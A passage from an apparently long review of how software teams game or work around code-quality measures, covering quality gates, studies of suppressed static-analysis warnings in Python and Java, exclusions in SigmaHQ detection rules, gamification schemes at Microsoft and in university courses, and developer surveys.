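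An issue also stops counting as new after the chosen period, even if it reached the main branch only because somebody overrode the gate or because the change was too small for the coverage check. If that period is 30 days, a red gate can turn green after 30 days without the team fixing anything. The issue is still in the overall code, but the default gate has no condition there. For code written by AI, Sonar recommends adding a coverage condition on the overall code, because some of the AI's work may be too old to count as new.

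Some users have wanted the same thing for all code. In *Possible to enforce all quality gate metrics on branches with less than 20 code lines?*, one user says that it is almost impossible to make sensible rules about coverage of new code, and that only the project's coverage after the merge matters. The gate couldn't check that figure for a proposed change, so the user wrote a script that fetched it from SonarQube and failed the build if it was too low. This is also an anecdote, but here the user worked around the gate to make it stricter.

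Gaudin's argument about old code depends on which code changes. If developers changed a random 20% each year, about a third of the original code would remain after five years. In practice they tend to return to the same files, so more would remain. This is mostly harmless for maintainability, because confusing code doesn't slow developers down if they never open the file. But the argument is bad when applied to security, because an attacker can exploit a vulnerability in a file that no developer has touched for ten years, and a gate that checks only new code will keep passing the project.

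## What developers do with warnings they do not fix

Developers who don't fix a warning can ignore it, or suppress it if a quality gate would otherwise block their change. In two studies, mostly of open-source code, developers often had a good reason to suppress a warning, but in a quarter to a half of cases, depending on the sample, the warning was right and they left the code as it was.

### What a suppression covers

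In Python, a leading underscore marks a name as internal, and Pylint warns when code elsewhere in the program uses it anyway. In this invented example, a comment suppresses the warning:

```python
total = account._balance  # pylint: disable=protected-access
```

Here the comment affects one check on one line. It would cover the rest of the block if it were on its own line inside a function, and the whole file if it were at the top. A developer can also switch the check off for the whole project in Pylint's settings, which is a rule change.

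Suppression is less precise in Java's compiler, where a developer annotates a class, a method or a variable and the annotation covers all of it. Someone who wants to silence one warning in a 50-line method may therefore have to silence every warning of that kind in the method, including any that later changes cause. *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression*, a specification from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, calls these annotations "quite blunt" for this reason.

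### Suppressions in Python projects

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, searched 6.7 million lines of code in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint and found 7,357 suppression comments, or about one per thousand lines. Fourteen projects had none, and one, salt, had 3,200. The count leaves out warnings filtered through a project's settings, which 26 of the 46 projects do, so developers of a project without suppression comments may have turned off unwanted checks there instead.

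More than a third of the suppressions concerned conventions, such as naming. Another 18% concerned code that catches every kind of error instead of a specific one, and 10% concerned possible bugs. Complexity warnings accounted for 447, or 6%. These suppressions are at least visible in the code, so a colleague can find them more easily than a method that someone split up only to satisfy the complexity limit.

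Hu and colleagues then examined the history of ten of the projects, each with at least 30 suppressions. The number of suppressions generally rose as the projects grew. Sudden increases mostly happened when developers worked through a backlog of warnings, fixing some and suppressing the rest. In one project, they added 55 suppressions in a single commit. Sudden drops often had nothing to do with repairs. When the developers of dgl deleted 199 files, the number of suppressions fell from 530 to 230. A manager tracking the number of suppressions could easily mistake a clean-up for carelessness when the number rose, or deleted files for a clean-up when it fell.

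In 17 of 23 commits that added suppressions, developers added them along with new code, nearly always in a separate commit before the final merge. This pattern fits developers clearing warnings to get a change past a gate, but it also fits developers who just like to tidy up before they finish.

About half of the suppressions in the ten projects (952 of 1,873) hid no warning. The table shows these by scope, together with 59 cases in which an existing suppression later hid additional warnings. The 59 cases come from the projects' histories, so they aren't a subset of the 1,873.

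| Scope | Suppressions | Hiding no warning | Cases that later hid more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1,027 | 473 (46%) | 4 |
| Block | 674 | 409 (61%) | 18 |
| Function | 61 | 29 (48%) | 1 |
| Class | 7 | 3 (43%) | 2 |
| File | 104 | 38 (37%) | 34 |
| Total | 1,873 | 952 (51%) | 59 |

A suppression can become useless when a developer fixes the problem but forgets to delete the comment. It can also stop working because the analyzer changes. Pylint's developers renamed one check, and 99 of the useless suppressions still used its old name. Projects on an older version of Pylint might have needed that name, and excluding those 99 would lower the useless share to about 46%. The share was half overall, but it ranged from 3 of 104 suppressions in one project to 136 of 138 in another.

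A suppression that hides nothing isn't gaming, since it doesn't change the warning count. But it may hide a warning later, as happened in six of the 59 cases. Together, the 59 suppressions hid at least 184 later warnings that the developers may never have seen. In 36 cases, different people had edited the file when the suppression was added and when the new warnings appeared.

More than half of the 59 cases involved comments that covered a whole file, though few suppressions have that scope. One such comment, on line 15 of a test file, at first hid three warnings about the use of an internal name. It later hid 56 more about a different internal name, all at least 264 lines further down. Tests often use internal names on purpose, so those 56 warnings may not have mattered, but the developers had no chance to decide whether they did.

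### The reasons developers gave

To find out why developers suppress warnings, Hu and colleagues read 46 commits that added or removed suppressions in the Python projects. They also wrote to 35 developers, and 11 replied. When nobody had recorded a reason, the researchers tried to work it out from the code.

The researchers also studied undergraduates who had built Android apps in teams for a graded course. The students had to fix every warning except those that were "truly unuseful", and justify in writing each one they left. The researchers treat these unfixed warnings as suppressions, even though the students didn't suppress them with comments in the code. The table's percentages for each group are calculated from the study's counts, and a warning with two reasons appears twice.

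| Reason | Python projects | Student projects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning was a false positive | 63 (31%) | 95 (38%) | 158 (34%) |
| The developer agreed with it but chose not to fix it | 100 (49%) | 23 (9%) | 123 (27%) |
| The analyzer had unsuitable settings | 0 | 97 (38%) | 97 (21%) |
| The message was misleading | 12 (6%) | 19 (8%) | 31 (7%) |
| The problem was in third-party code | 9 (4%) | 19 (8%) | 28 (6%) |
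| Unknown | 22 (11%) | 0 | 22 (5%) |

False positives are the most common reason overall, but one fault in one tool accounts for 51 of the 158. PMD, one of the students' analyzers, used a JavaScript parser that couldn't handle two of the language's keywords, so PMD reported necessary error-handling code as unnecessary. Without those 51, the share of false positives falls from 34% to 26%.

In the Python projects, developers most often suppressed a warning because they accepted it but decided against fixing it. In 73 of those 100 cases, the team preferred its own coding convention. One developer kept a function name that broke Pylint's naming style because it matched the name in an outside library. In another 26 cases, fixing the warning seemed like too much work for too little benefit. One such fix would have meant documenting 21 methods that the developers considered self-explanatory. They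 could have lowered the warning count by adding descriptions that only repeated the methods' names, but suppressing the warnings was more honest and probably better for the code.

The student course is the closest either study comes to a code-quality target, because the students' grade depended on how they dealt with the warnings. Only 9% of their reasons fall under a decision not to fix a correct warning, compared with 49% in the Python projects. The tools and languages were different, which may explain much of the gap. But the students may also have avoided writing "it was too much work" in a graded report and given more acceptable reasons instead. The researchers also excluded 34 of the 274 remaining warnings because the students had left them unfixed by mistake. That makes sense in a study of valid reasons for suppression, but it removes the cases most likely to show students dismissing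 warnings they should have fixed.

### Suppressions in Java projects

*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) studied 1,425 open-source Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. These analyzers look for patterns in compiled code that often indicate a bug. Developers can suppress a warning with an annotation in the code or a filter rule in a separate file. Filters appeared in 168 projects and annotations in 91. Twenty projects used both, and about five in six used neither.

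Filters can cover much more code than annotations, but only about one filter entry in nine applied to a whole project. Most applied to a single class or method, so developers were mainly making specific exceptions rather than silencing the analyzer altogether.

Two of the researchers read a random sample of 368 filter entries and 340 annotations, along with the code they applied to, and sorted each entry and annotation by its apparent reason. They worked independently and agreed on 84% of the filters and 91% of the annotations.

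| Apparent reason | Filters | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 17 (5%) | 15 (4%) |
| Unactionable: the tool made a wrong assumption | 148 (40%) | 115 (34%) |
| Unactionable: test code | 25 (7%) | 55 (16%) |
| Unactionable: outside the scope of the analysis | 77 (21%) | 39 (11%) |
| Technical debt: easy to fix | 53 (14%) | 96 (28%) |
| Technical debt: hard to fix | 48 (13%) | 20 (6%) |

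Unactionable warnings, which match the tool's description of a problem but don't call for a change, made up 68% of the filters and 61% of the annotations. Technical debt, which here means a correct warning that the developers didn't act on, made up 27% of the filters and 34% of the annotations. The annotation column of the published table gives a total of 101 for technical debt, the same as for filters, but its two subcategories add up to 116. The correct total must be 116, because it matches the printed 34% and brings the column total to 340.

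The 96 easy repairs look the most suspicious, since the developer apparently wrote an annotation instead of making a simple correction. Liargkovas and colleagues suggest that some developers didn't think the repair was worth making straight away, and may have left the annotation as a reminder to come back later. Hu and colleagues saw this happen in Python, where developers had fixed the underlying problem in 5 of the 23 commits that removed suppressions.

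### Why the two studies disagree about false positives

False positives account for 34% of the reasons in one study and 4–5% in the other. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers defined the term. In the student projects, PMD treated tests written with Espresso, a framework for testing Android apps, as ordinary Java tests and gave incorrect warnings about their assertions. Hu and colleagues count these warnings as false positives. Liargkovas and colleagues would probably attribute them to a wrong assumption by the tool or to test code, and so call them unactionable.

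If wrong assumptions count as false positives, the Java figures rise to 45% for filters and 38% for annotations, both above the 34% in the other study. This probably overstates the false positives, because the Java researchers' category also includes warnings whose fix would have made the code needlessly complicated. Hu and colleagues would have classed at least some of those as a developer's decision.

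Changing the other study's definition instead narrows the gap less. If Hu and colleagues had left out all the warnings caused by poor support for a framework or library, false positives would still have accounted for 23% of the reasons. Also leaving out those caused by the faulty JavaScript parser lowers this to about 13%, still well above 4–5%. Some of the remaining difference may be real, since an analyzer can usually determine less about the data in Python code than in compiled Java. The definitions probably explain most of the gap, but confirming this would require classifying the same suppressions under both schemes.

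*A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) uses a third definition, broader than the other two. It treats every warning that developers don't address as non-actionable, even if they never ran the analyzer. That may be good enough for predicting which warnings developers will act on, but it is useless for detecting gaming because it puts a real defect that someone silenced to reach a target in the same category as a false alarm.

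### How much of this could be gaming

Once false positives and wrong assumptions are excluded, the main candidates for gaming are correct warnings that developers chose not to fix. These account for 27% of the reasons in Hu and colleagues' full sample, 49% in their Python projects, and 27–34% of the suppressions in the Java projects. But they include the house conventions and the methods that needed no documentation, and most were probably left unfixed because of ordinary decisions about what was worth doing.

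But these percentages don't set an upper limit on gaming at companies, because neither study observed a team that a manager judged by its warning count. In a survey that Hu and colleagues cite, 46% of developers said they suppress warnings, but the survey doesn't show how many do it to reach a target. A team under pressure would presumably suppress more correct warnings than these projects did, and might be less candid about its reasons.

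A company could test for this by comparing suppressions from before and after it introduced a target. If developers are gaming the target, suppressions should rise and a larger share of them should hide defects that an independent reviewer considers real. A rise alone wouldn't show gaming, because a stricter gate also leads to more honest dismissals.

### Exclusions in security rules

Suppressions also accumulate in computer security, where there is better evidence of how long they last. Security teams use detection rules to search records of computer activity for signs of an attack. If a harmless backup program keeps triggering a rule, an analyst can add an exclusion that stops the rule from raising alerts for that program.

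*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) analysed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of these rules. Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up ignoring more than they did at the start and 37 ended up ignoring less.

The researchers estimate that 87% of exclusions are still in force after three years, adjusting for how long they could follow each one. About half of the removals happened within six months, and hardly any after two years. Developers in the Python projects similarly either removed suppressions fairly soon or left them for years.

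Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest this happens because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alert that might have made somebody reconsider it. They didn't test this directly, but it fits their finding that maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular method of attack. If maintainers had been reviewing exclusions by importance, they would probably have removed those first.

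Broad exclusions seem to stay in place even when maintainers want them narrowed. One rule flags programs that load a Windows component ransomware can use just before encrypting files. In October 2022, its maintainers excluded every program in the Program Files folders and left a comment asking users to replace the folders with the specific programs they run. Three and a half years later, the public rule still had the broad exclusion.

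The counts depend on an automatic classifier. One of the researchers checked its results by hand and found that 48 of the 58 detected exclusions that could be judged were genuine. The study covers only one public collection, whose maintainers had no target for the number of alerts. But it shows that exclusions can accumulate through many sensible decisions, so a growing number of suppressions is weak evidence of gaming.

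### Making suppressions easier to review

A team can ask developers to explain each suppression. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its C++ tools would let developers record a reason in the suppression itself, as in this invented example:

```cpp
#pragma warning(suppress : 26481, justification : "p + 1 stays inside the array")
```

With the right options, the analyzer also logs suppressed warnings and the reasons developers gave for suppressing them, so a reviewer can read them all in one place. The reason is optional. Microsoft's sample code gives "This attribute suppresses Bounds rules #1" as its reason, which repeats what the code does without explaining why.

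A team could require developers to give a reason for silencing a warning, but software can check only that they wrote something, so somebody has to read the reasons, as the researchers did with the students' reports. Where people read them, the requirement should discourage gaming, because a developer who silences a correct warning has to either admit it or write something false under her own name. The reasons would also provide evidence about motive that the code alone can't.

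Tools can also report suppressions that hide nothing. Pylint has an option for this, though it is off by default. OpenJDK's specification proposes similar reports for Java, after an analysis found more than 400 unneeded suppressions in the Java Development Kit. A suppression annotation is unneeded if removing it wouldn't produce a new warning in the code it covers when the relevant check is on. If two nested annotations suppress the same warning, the compiler treats the outer one as unneeded, which encourages developers to apply suppressions to as little code as possible.

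Some of these annotations never suppressed a warning. According to OpenJDK, developers add them while writing the code because they expect a warning, and the compiler reports nothing whether or not they guessed correctly. Removing old annotations by hand is tedious because somebody has to check whether each is still needed.

Before Archie Cobbs proposed the new compiler warning, he submitted a dozen sets of changes to remove unneeded annotations across the development kit, according to *RFR*, his message to the project's reviewers (Cobbs, 2025). Other developers added new ones faster than he could remove them. Cobbs concluded that the clean-up would last only if the build failed whenever somebody added another.

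Developers could get around even that by suppressing the new warning too. The specification allows this for good reasons. For example, code may have to compile under two versions of Java, only one of which gives the original warning. OpenJDK's *RFR* shows that the change was still under review in early 2026. Other developers' recent work had caused new warnings about unneeded suppressions, and the proposed code already included a step to suppress those warnings.

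This check would tidy up the code and reduce the number of warnings that developers hide by accident, but it wouldn't catch gaming. A suppression that hides a real defect still suppresses a warning, so the compiler would classify it as needed.

Old suppressions could also come up for review automatically. Hu and colleagues suggest that tools show developers a suppressed warning again after a certain time, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest giving each exclusion an expiry or review date. This would help developers revisit honest decisions that have gone out of date. A developer gaming the count could still renew the suppression, but would have to do so at every review.

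A manager who still wants a number could count open and suppressed warnings together, since suppressing a warning about a real defect wouldn't lower that total. But dismissing a false positive wouldn't lower it either, so the team would have a reason to rewrite good code just to remove the warning. The total would also have to include warnings from checks the team has turned off in its settings. Otherwise, developers could lower it by turning off checks instead of suppressing individual warnings.

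## Companies and courses that turned quality scores into a game

Some companies and university courses have set up competitions for better code-quality scores, with badges, rankings or prizes, a practice known as gamification. Neither study of suppressions observed developers competing in this way. Most of the reported schemes seem to have done little harm, which suggests that targets don't always corrupt the work, though few of the schemes gave anyone much reason to cheat.

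### An easy first task at Microsoft

Microsoft tracks how long new engineers take to submit their first pull request, and aims for seven days. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes how one organisation of about 4,000 developers inside the company deliberately gamed this measure by giving newcomers a trivial first task. The time to a first pull request improved by 30%, and over their first twelve months these newcomers submitted 23% more pull requests than a control group.

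Houck and colleagues, who work on the measurement system, use interviews to explain why the gain lasted. Even to correct a typo, a newcomer has to set up the programming environment, find the right file and learn how the team reviews changes. If that is right, "gaming" is the wrong word for what the organisation did, because its newcomers really were ready to contribute sooner, which is what the measure is meant to indicate.

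Selection could explain some or all of the 23%, however. Houck and colleagues don't say how the organisation decided who got a trivial task and who went into the control group. If the teams that volunteered were better at welcoming newcomers, or worked in smaller pull requests, their new engineers would have submitted more anyway. The same doubt applies to the paper's finding that the time a newcomer takes to reach a tenth pull request helps to predict output over the next two years. Capable engineers on well-run teams probably reach ten sooner and produce more later. Hurrying everybody to ten wouldn't make them capable, an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

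The earlier start explains very little by itself. If newcomers normally took 20 days to start, a 30% improvement would save six days, or less than 2% of a year. A more troubling possibility is that people whose first pull request was tiny learned to keep submitting tiny ones. Houck and colleagues don't report the sizes of the pull requests, and they warn elsewhere in the paper that pull requests measure activity, not value.

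Microsoft also has an AI onboarding tool, FirstMate, that cut the time to a first pull request by 65% by automating the setup and the search for documentation, without making the task itself easier. The explanation from the interviews was that newcomers benefit because they have to work through the setup. If so, a tool that does it for them could shorten the time to a first pull request but remove part of that benefit.

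In a second Microsoft case, in late 2025, the leaders of an organisation with thousands of developers set an explicit target of at least 25 hours of uninterrupted time a week for the fifth of developers who had the least. Within eight weeks, developers had gained an average of 2.1 hours a week, twice as much as a control group. "Bad days", on which a developer meets too much friction such as failed builds or interruptions, fell by 25%. About half of that fall followed directly from the target, because a lack of uninterrupted time helps make a day count as bad. The rest is better evidence that the work improved, because developers could have met the target by filling their calendars with fictitious appointments, but that would not have fixed problems such as failed builds.

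### Badges in 333 projects

In *Achievement Unlocked*, Ayoup, Costa and Shihab (2022) studied a multinational company with more than 20,000 technology staff. In January 2019, the company began awarding badges for DevOps practices, which automate the testing and release of software. The badges appeared on each project's home page. They were voluntary, and they went to teams because the company didn't want to single out individuals.

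Each badge had a requirement that software could check. A team earned the code-review badge if colleagues had commented on at least 10% of its pull requests, and another badge if all its unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) ran in under five minutes. The researchers could reconstruct five of the nine badges for the year before the scheme, so they compared how fast those five practices spread before and after January 2019.

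The number of projects that ran automated tests on every build rose by more than 75% in a year, and the number with automated deployment rose by more than 60%. The number with automated checks after deployment rose by more than 650%, but from a very low base, because the company's tools had only recently made them possible. Automated deployment from the build system nearly doubled, but it rose fastest after the company published written guidelines, six months before the badges. The fifth practice, releasing mostly from one branch, was already common and hardly changed.

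The badges were supposed to speed up delivery and improve the software. Ayoup and colleagues compared ten project measures before and after teams earned all the badges in each of six categories. They found a significant change in seven of the 60 combinations of measure and category.

| Badges earned | Projects | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 19 | Changes reached customers sooner |
| Quality tooling, such as static analyzers | 17 | Developers spent less time on each task |
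| Deployment | 10 | Fewer pull requests per developer |
| Testing | 27 | Fewer commits and pull requests per developer, slower resolution of issues, a larger share of bug fixes |

At the 5% level, about three of 60 comparisons would look significant by chance, so some of the seven are probably noise. According to one passage in the study, tasks took longer after teams earned the quality-tooling badge, but according to the study's table and summary, they took less time. Neither the share of builds that succeeded nor the number of releases changed significantly for any badge. The increase in bug fixes is ambiguous, since better tests could have exposed old bugs or the teams could have introduced more new ones.

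For most categories, then, a team could earn the badges without any visible change in the measures the company cared about. Teams may have been doing the minimum, or the practices may be useful but take longer than six months to show benefits.

The researchers invited 600 developers to a survey and 45 replied. Of these, 73% found the badges helpful and 62% had seen tangible benefits, mostly easier deployments. Only three said that pressure from management motivated them. A minority were critical. One wrote that "people are just getting badges for the sake of getting it to show off". Another felt "forced to try and keep the metrics right" and had changed practices that already worked. The company had told everyone that the badges were optional, but at least one developer didn't experience them that way. This fits Austin's doubt that people treat a visible measure as mere information.

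A third developer asked how a team could run all its tests, including slow ones, and still keep the badge for fast tests. The team could earn the badge honestly by making the tests faster, which may be hard. It could also delete the slow tests, or move them to a suite that the badge doesn't cover, which would be displacement. Nobody in the survey admitted to doing either. The review badge is even easier to game, because a team meets its requirement if a colleague writes "looks good" on one pull request in ten.

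### A penalty and a leaderboard in Valladolid

Teachers at the University of Valladolid in Spain have tried several ways to get software students to care about SonarQube's results. In 2017–18 they gave one course a SonarQube server and encouraged everyone to use it, but no student had run an analysis by the end of the course.

*Carrot and Stick approaches revisited when managing Technical Debt* (Crespo, Gonzalez-Escribano and Piattini, 2021) compared the next two years. In 2018–19, teams of three or four students could lose up to 10% of their mark for the code if their project failed a quality gate. The code was worth three points out of ten, so the maximum penalty was 0.3 points. Twelve of the 13 teams lost marks.

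In 2019–20 the teachers replaced the penalty with a contest. A team qualified if it passed the same gate and its program did everything the assignment required. The teachers then added up each team's technical-debt ratio, share of duplicated code, and estimated repair effort for bugs and for security problems. The team with the lowest total won, and the top three teams gained 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 points. A public leaderboard updated after every analysis.

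Five teams soon tied at zero, the best possible score. They kept going because the rules broke ties with a list of further measures. The table compares 13 projects from the contest year with 11 from the penalty year.

| Measure, relative to code size | Role in the contest | Result in the contest year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical debt | Main score | Better, large difference |
| Duplicated code | Main score | Better, large difference |
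| Security repair effort | Main score | Better, medium difference |
| Bug repair effort | Main score | No clear difference |
| Maintainability issues | Only through the debt ratio and one tie-breaker | Better, large difference |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Sixth tie-breaker | Worse, but possibly by chance |
| Cognitive complexity | Seventh tie-breaker | Worse, large difference |
| Comments | Eighth tie-breaker | Better, medium difference |

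Cognitive complexity is a related measure of how hard code is to follow. Crespo and colleagues draw no conclusion from either complexity measure, partly because they tested only whether the contest year was better. Cognitive complexity was so much worse that year that a test for a difference in either direction would have found one. They also note that the two years had different assignments, which may need code of different complexity. That objection is fair, but it also applies to some extent to the favourable results. The pattern would fit Austin's model, except that comments improved even though they counted least.

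The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of rewards from that of penalties. The first prize was three times the largest penalty, only the contest had a live ranking, and the contest took place during the first Covid lockdown. Crespo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with better controls, in which researchers divided 35 programming students at random and ranked some of them by the cyclomatic complexity of their code. The ranked students wrote less complex code. This shows that ranking students on a measure can change their scores on it, but not that their code became easier to understand.

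One incident in the contest looks a little like gaming. The team that finished first didn't get its bonus because its program lacked some of the required functions. A smaller program has fewer places for problems, and SonarQube doesn't detect missing features. The team may have cut features to protect its score, or it may have run out of time. The teachers caught the missing functions only because they had made a complete program a condition of the bonus and checked for it.

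### An earlier contest with a hidden ranking

The same university's other study, *The role of awareness and gamification on technical debt management* (2022), by Crespo González-Carvajal, López-Nozal and colleagues, compared three successive years of an optional course, with 77 students and 79 usable projects. The first group learned about technical debt and had several analysis tools in their code editors. The second also had SonarQube, which analysed their code every time they uploaded it. The third had all of this and a contest, held in 2018–19, before the leaderboard.

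To enter the contest, a student needed tests that all passed and covered at least 95% of the outcomes of conditions, no known bugs or vulnerabilities, no more than 1% duplicated code and at most five hours of debt. The points were then

points = 3 × coverage + (300 − minutes of debt) + (100 − duplication)

with coverage and duplication in per cent. A perfect project scored 700. Each minute of debt cost one point and each percentage point of coverage was worth three, so a student at 96% coverage gained as much by removing three minutes of debt as by reaching 97%. The best ten students received between 0.1 and 1 extra point out of ten on their final grade, after the teachers had checked by hand that their programs were complete.

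The feedback from SonarQube made a large difference in the individual projects, where the second group had far less debt and far fewer maintainability issues for the size of their code than the first. Adding the contest did not significantly improve debt, maintainability issues or coverage any further. With only 16 projects in each of those two groups, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, and students who already had little debt could not reduce it much further.

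The share of comments rose from 19% to 27% in the contest year, although comments earned no points. A teacher had noticed that students were writing fewer comments and had stressed them in class, which seems to have been enough to produce the increase.

Some students told the researchers that when they ran out of ideas, they looked for simpler ways to write the same program, hoping to improve the ratio of tests to code, which was the first tie-breaker. They also improved their comments in the hope of better marks. They were chasing a score, but a teacher would probably have been happy to see these changes. The students also complained that they couldn't see the ranking until the end, so the teachers built the live leaderboard.

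Together, the two studies suggest that much of the leaderboard's advantage may have come from getting students to look at SonarQube's results regularly, and less from the competition.

### The green tick

In *How Junior Developers Deal with Their Technical Debt?*, Gilson, Morales-Trujillo and Mathews (2020) studied 60 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The students worked in eight teams, and each team built a web application over a year. The teams had to install SonarQube, and the teachers commented on its results several times, but students earned no marks for using it or for their scores.

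In five of the eight teams, the number of maintainability issues generally rose, and the teachers' comments had no visible effect. One team kept its count low all year and ended with eight issues, and another cut its count from 367 to 72 near the end. All six students who took part in a discussion said that pressure to add features had kept them from spending much time on repairs.

The students nevertheless valued SonarQube's letter grades. Of the 25 who answered a survey, 22 looked at the maintainability grade, and 12 ranked reliability as the most important measure. In the discussion, three students admitted they didn't fully understand these composite grades. Another recalled that "[they] were so happy when [they] got that green tick".

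The tick was a poor measure of maintainability. All eight teams finished with an A for maintainability, but one had 8 issues and another had 547 in a program of similar size, or about 0.6 and 38 per thousand lines. A student who cared only about the grade had no reason to fix any of the 547. The grade didn't distort anyone's work here, but people who had stopped looking at the details could be reassured by it.

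The students also ignored some warnings for a good reason. SonarQube flagged repeated text in their error messages, but they thought that fixing this would make the code "horribly unreadable". They might have fixed it anyway if marks had been at stake.

### A league table for companies

CodeScene, a Swedish company that sells a code analyzer, has proposed a similar competition between companies. *Industrial Code Quality Benchmarks* (Borg, Udayakumar and Tornhill, 2024) analyzed more than 1,000 projects from CodeScene's customers using CodeHealth, the company's own score, which runs up to 10 and falls as the analyzer finds more problems. The paper suggests ranking companies by their scores, because a low rank might persuade managers to pay for repairs.

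Most projects already score well. The most common average score is about 9.5, while the worst tenth fall below 5.9. Borg and colleagues see a problem with so many companies scoring near the top, because a tiny change in score could move a company many places in a ranking. They don't know whether companies would find that motivating or arbitrary.

Entries in the proposed scheme would be anonymous, which should limit boasting and embarrassment. Companies could compare themselves with others of similar size or in the same industry. Borg and colleagues would judge the scheme's success by the health of "hotspots", the files that developers have changed most often in the past year.

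Like the technical-debt ratio, the overall average improves when a company adds clean code, even if nobody touches the bad code. The hotspot score wouldn't improve this way unless developers kept changing the new code. A team could still split a bad hotspot into new files with little history, but that takes more effort and might improve the code.

Borg and colleagues plan no rules against cheating, because they expect each company's own development policies to be sufficient. The only trick they consider is deleting large parts of the code to get rid of its problems, which they dismiss as unrealistic. They are surely right about companies with paying customers, though the winning team in Valladolid did top a ranking with an incomplete program. Padding and suppression seem more likely, because customers wouldn't notice them. The proposal also mentions that CodeScene could later extend the rankings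 to departments and teams. That would increase the risk, because teams would know that a manager could see which one was last and act on it.

### Cheap shortcuts and small stakes

Houck and colleagues advise companies to expect gaming and plan for it. They argue that if people can improve a measure by doing the right thing, gaming it is no different from real improvement, and that if people can improve it only by doing the wrong thing, the company should choose another measure. Teams can improve most code measures either way. For example, one of Microsoft's main measures of quality is the number of pull requests per incident. A team can raise it by causing fewer incidents, but also by splitting its pull requests or not reporting minor incidents.

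It matters more which way of meeting the target is easiest. The easiest way to speed up a first pull request was to make it trivial, but newcomers still had to do the setup the company wanted. In the Valladolid contests, the students' programs were small and new, so fixing a problem may have taken little longer than hiding it. The badge for fast tests is different, because deleting a slow test is much easier than speeding it up.

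Nobody's pay is known to have depended on these scores. Microsoft provides no dashboard for individuals and says it never uses the measures to evaluate them. The students in Valladolid had a comparable stake, but it was at most one point in ten, and their teachers checked that the programs were complete.

These cases show that a target doesn't always corrupt the work. They can't show whether low stakes or the lack of a tempting shortcut did more to prevent harm, because no scheme offered a large reward that could be earned in an easy but harmful way. A company that tied bonuses to the badge for fast tests would come close to offering one, and it could measure the effect by counting how many slow tests disappeared.

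## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Companies rarely publish data on gaming, but surveys and interviews with developers are easier to find. Many developers say they suppress warnings, and engineers object far more to measures of individuals than to measures of code. Some also find their team's measures helpful. None of these surveys reliably measures how often gaming happens.

### Where the 46% comes from

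The figure Hu and colleagues cite, that 46% of developers report suppressing warnings, comes from an anonymous survey at Microsoft. Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, invited 2,000 randomly chosen developers at the company, and 375 replied. The survey was about what developers want from an analyzer, and the paper treats suppression as a popular feature. It reports that 46% "use some mechanism to suppress warnings" but paraphrases the survey question.

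The main mechanisms were a project-wide configuration file, annotations, comments, a separate suppression file, and comparison with an earlier version of the code. A project-wide setting changes the rules, and comparison with an earlier version hides old warnings, much as a gate on new code does. The 46% therefore covers more kinds of behaviour than the Python comments that Hu and colleagues counted.

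In the same survey, 30% said they didn't use analyzers. If the 46% is a share of all respondents, as the wording suggests, about two-thirds of the developers who use an analyzer suppress warnings. The 46% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Four in five people contacted didn't reply, which could skew the figure more if those annoyed by analyzers were more likely to answer.

Christakis and Bird don't report why developers suppressed warnings, or whether a manager was counting them. Their other results suggest that the reasons were mostly innocent. The biggest complaint was that analyzers turn on the wrong checks by default, such as a naming convention the team doesn't use. Unclear messages came second and false positives third. Only 24% would accept an analyzer that was wrong in a fifth of its warnings. In *Understanding Why and Predicting When Developers Adhere to Code-Quality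 Standards*, Motwani and Brun add that Microsoft's developers often consider accurate warnings not worth fixing. This was also the most common reason for leaving warnings unfixed in the Python projects.

Of the 9% who had stopped using analyzers, about a quarter (only about eight people) said they stopped because their team no longer required it. This is one small sign of pressure, since they had presumably been running the tool because they had to. People in that position have more reason than most to get rid of warnings by the quickest means.

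### How often developers change the settings

In *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?*, Umann and Porkoláb review six surveys and interview studies published between 2013 and 2024, including the Microsoft one. None of the findings they summarise is about targets, bonuses or gaming, but some are relevant to rule changes.

In a 2024 survey of 175 users of security analyzers, 54% said they didn't configure their tools. SonarQube was the most popular tool and the least configured. Users who did change the settings switched checks on more often than off. This is mild evidence against the idea that teams routinely weaken the rules to get a better score. But one administrator may control the settings for hundreds of projects, in which case nearly every developer could truthfully say they had never changed them. People who use security tools may also be unusually tolerant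 of extra warnings, since other surveys found that developers prefer fewer false positives.

In a 2022 study, about 30% of developers used an analyzer because of company policy, while almost 80% said it helped them write better code. They investigated only about 65% of its reports in detail, so they may have dismissed some warnings without properly considering them, rather than to game a target.

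Some teams don't block pull requests or otherwise enforce an analyzer's findings, so developers can ignore its warnings without having to game the check. Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2019) surveyed 56 developers and interviewed 11 people. According to Umann and Porkoláb, the reasons for not enforcing the findings were that the tools were "buggy" and hard to configure.

### The questions that engineers called unwise

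Microsoft engineers have also said what they would rather nobody measured. In *Analyze This! 145 Questions for Data Scientists in Software Engineering*, Begel and Zimmermann (2013) asked 1,500 engineers what they would like data scientists to find out about software development, and condensed the 203 replies into 145 questions. They then sent a second survey to another 2,500 engineers, and 607 of them each rated how important it was "to have a software data analytics team answer this question" for some of the questions. The possible answers were essential, worthwhile, unimportant, unwise and "I don't understand".

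| Question, shortened | Unwise | Essential or worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal traits, such as age or IQ, go with productivity? | 25.5% | 44.5% |
| Which coding measures, such as lines of code, go with productivity? | 22.0% | 56.9% |
| What metrics can be used to compare employees? | 21.3% | 67.6% |
| How can we measure an employee's productivity? | 20.9% | 70.9% |
| Is the number of bugs a good measure of a developer? | 17.2% | 54.3% |
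| Can I generate 100% test coverage? | 14.4% | 44.1% |
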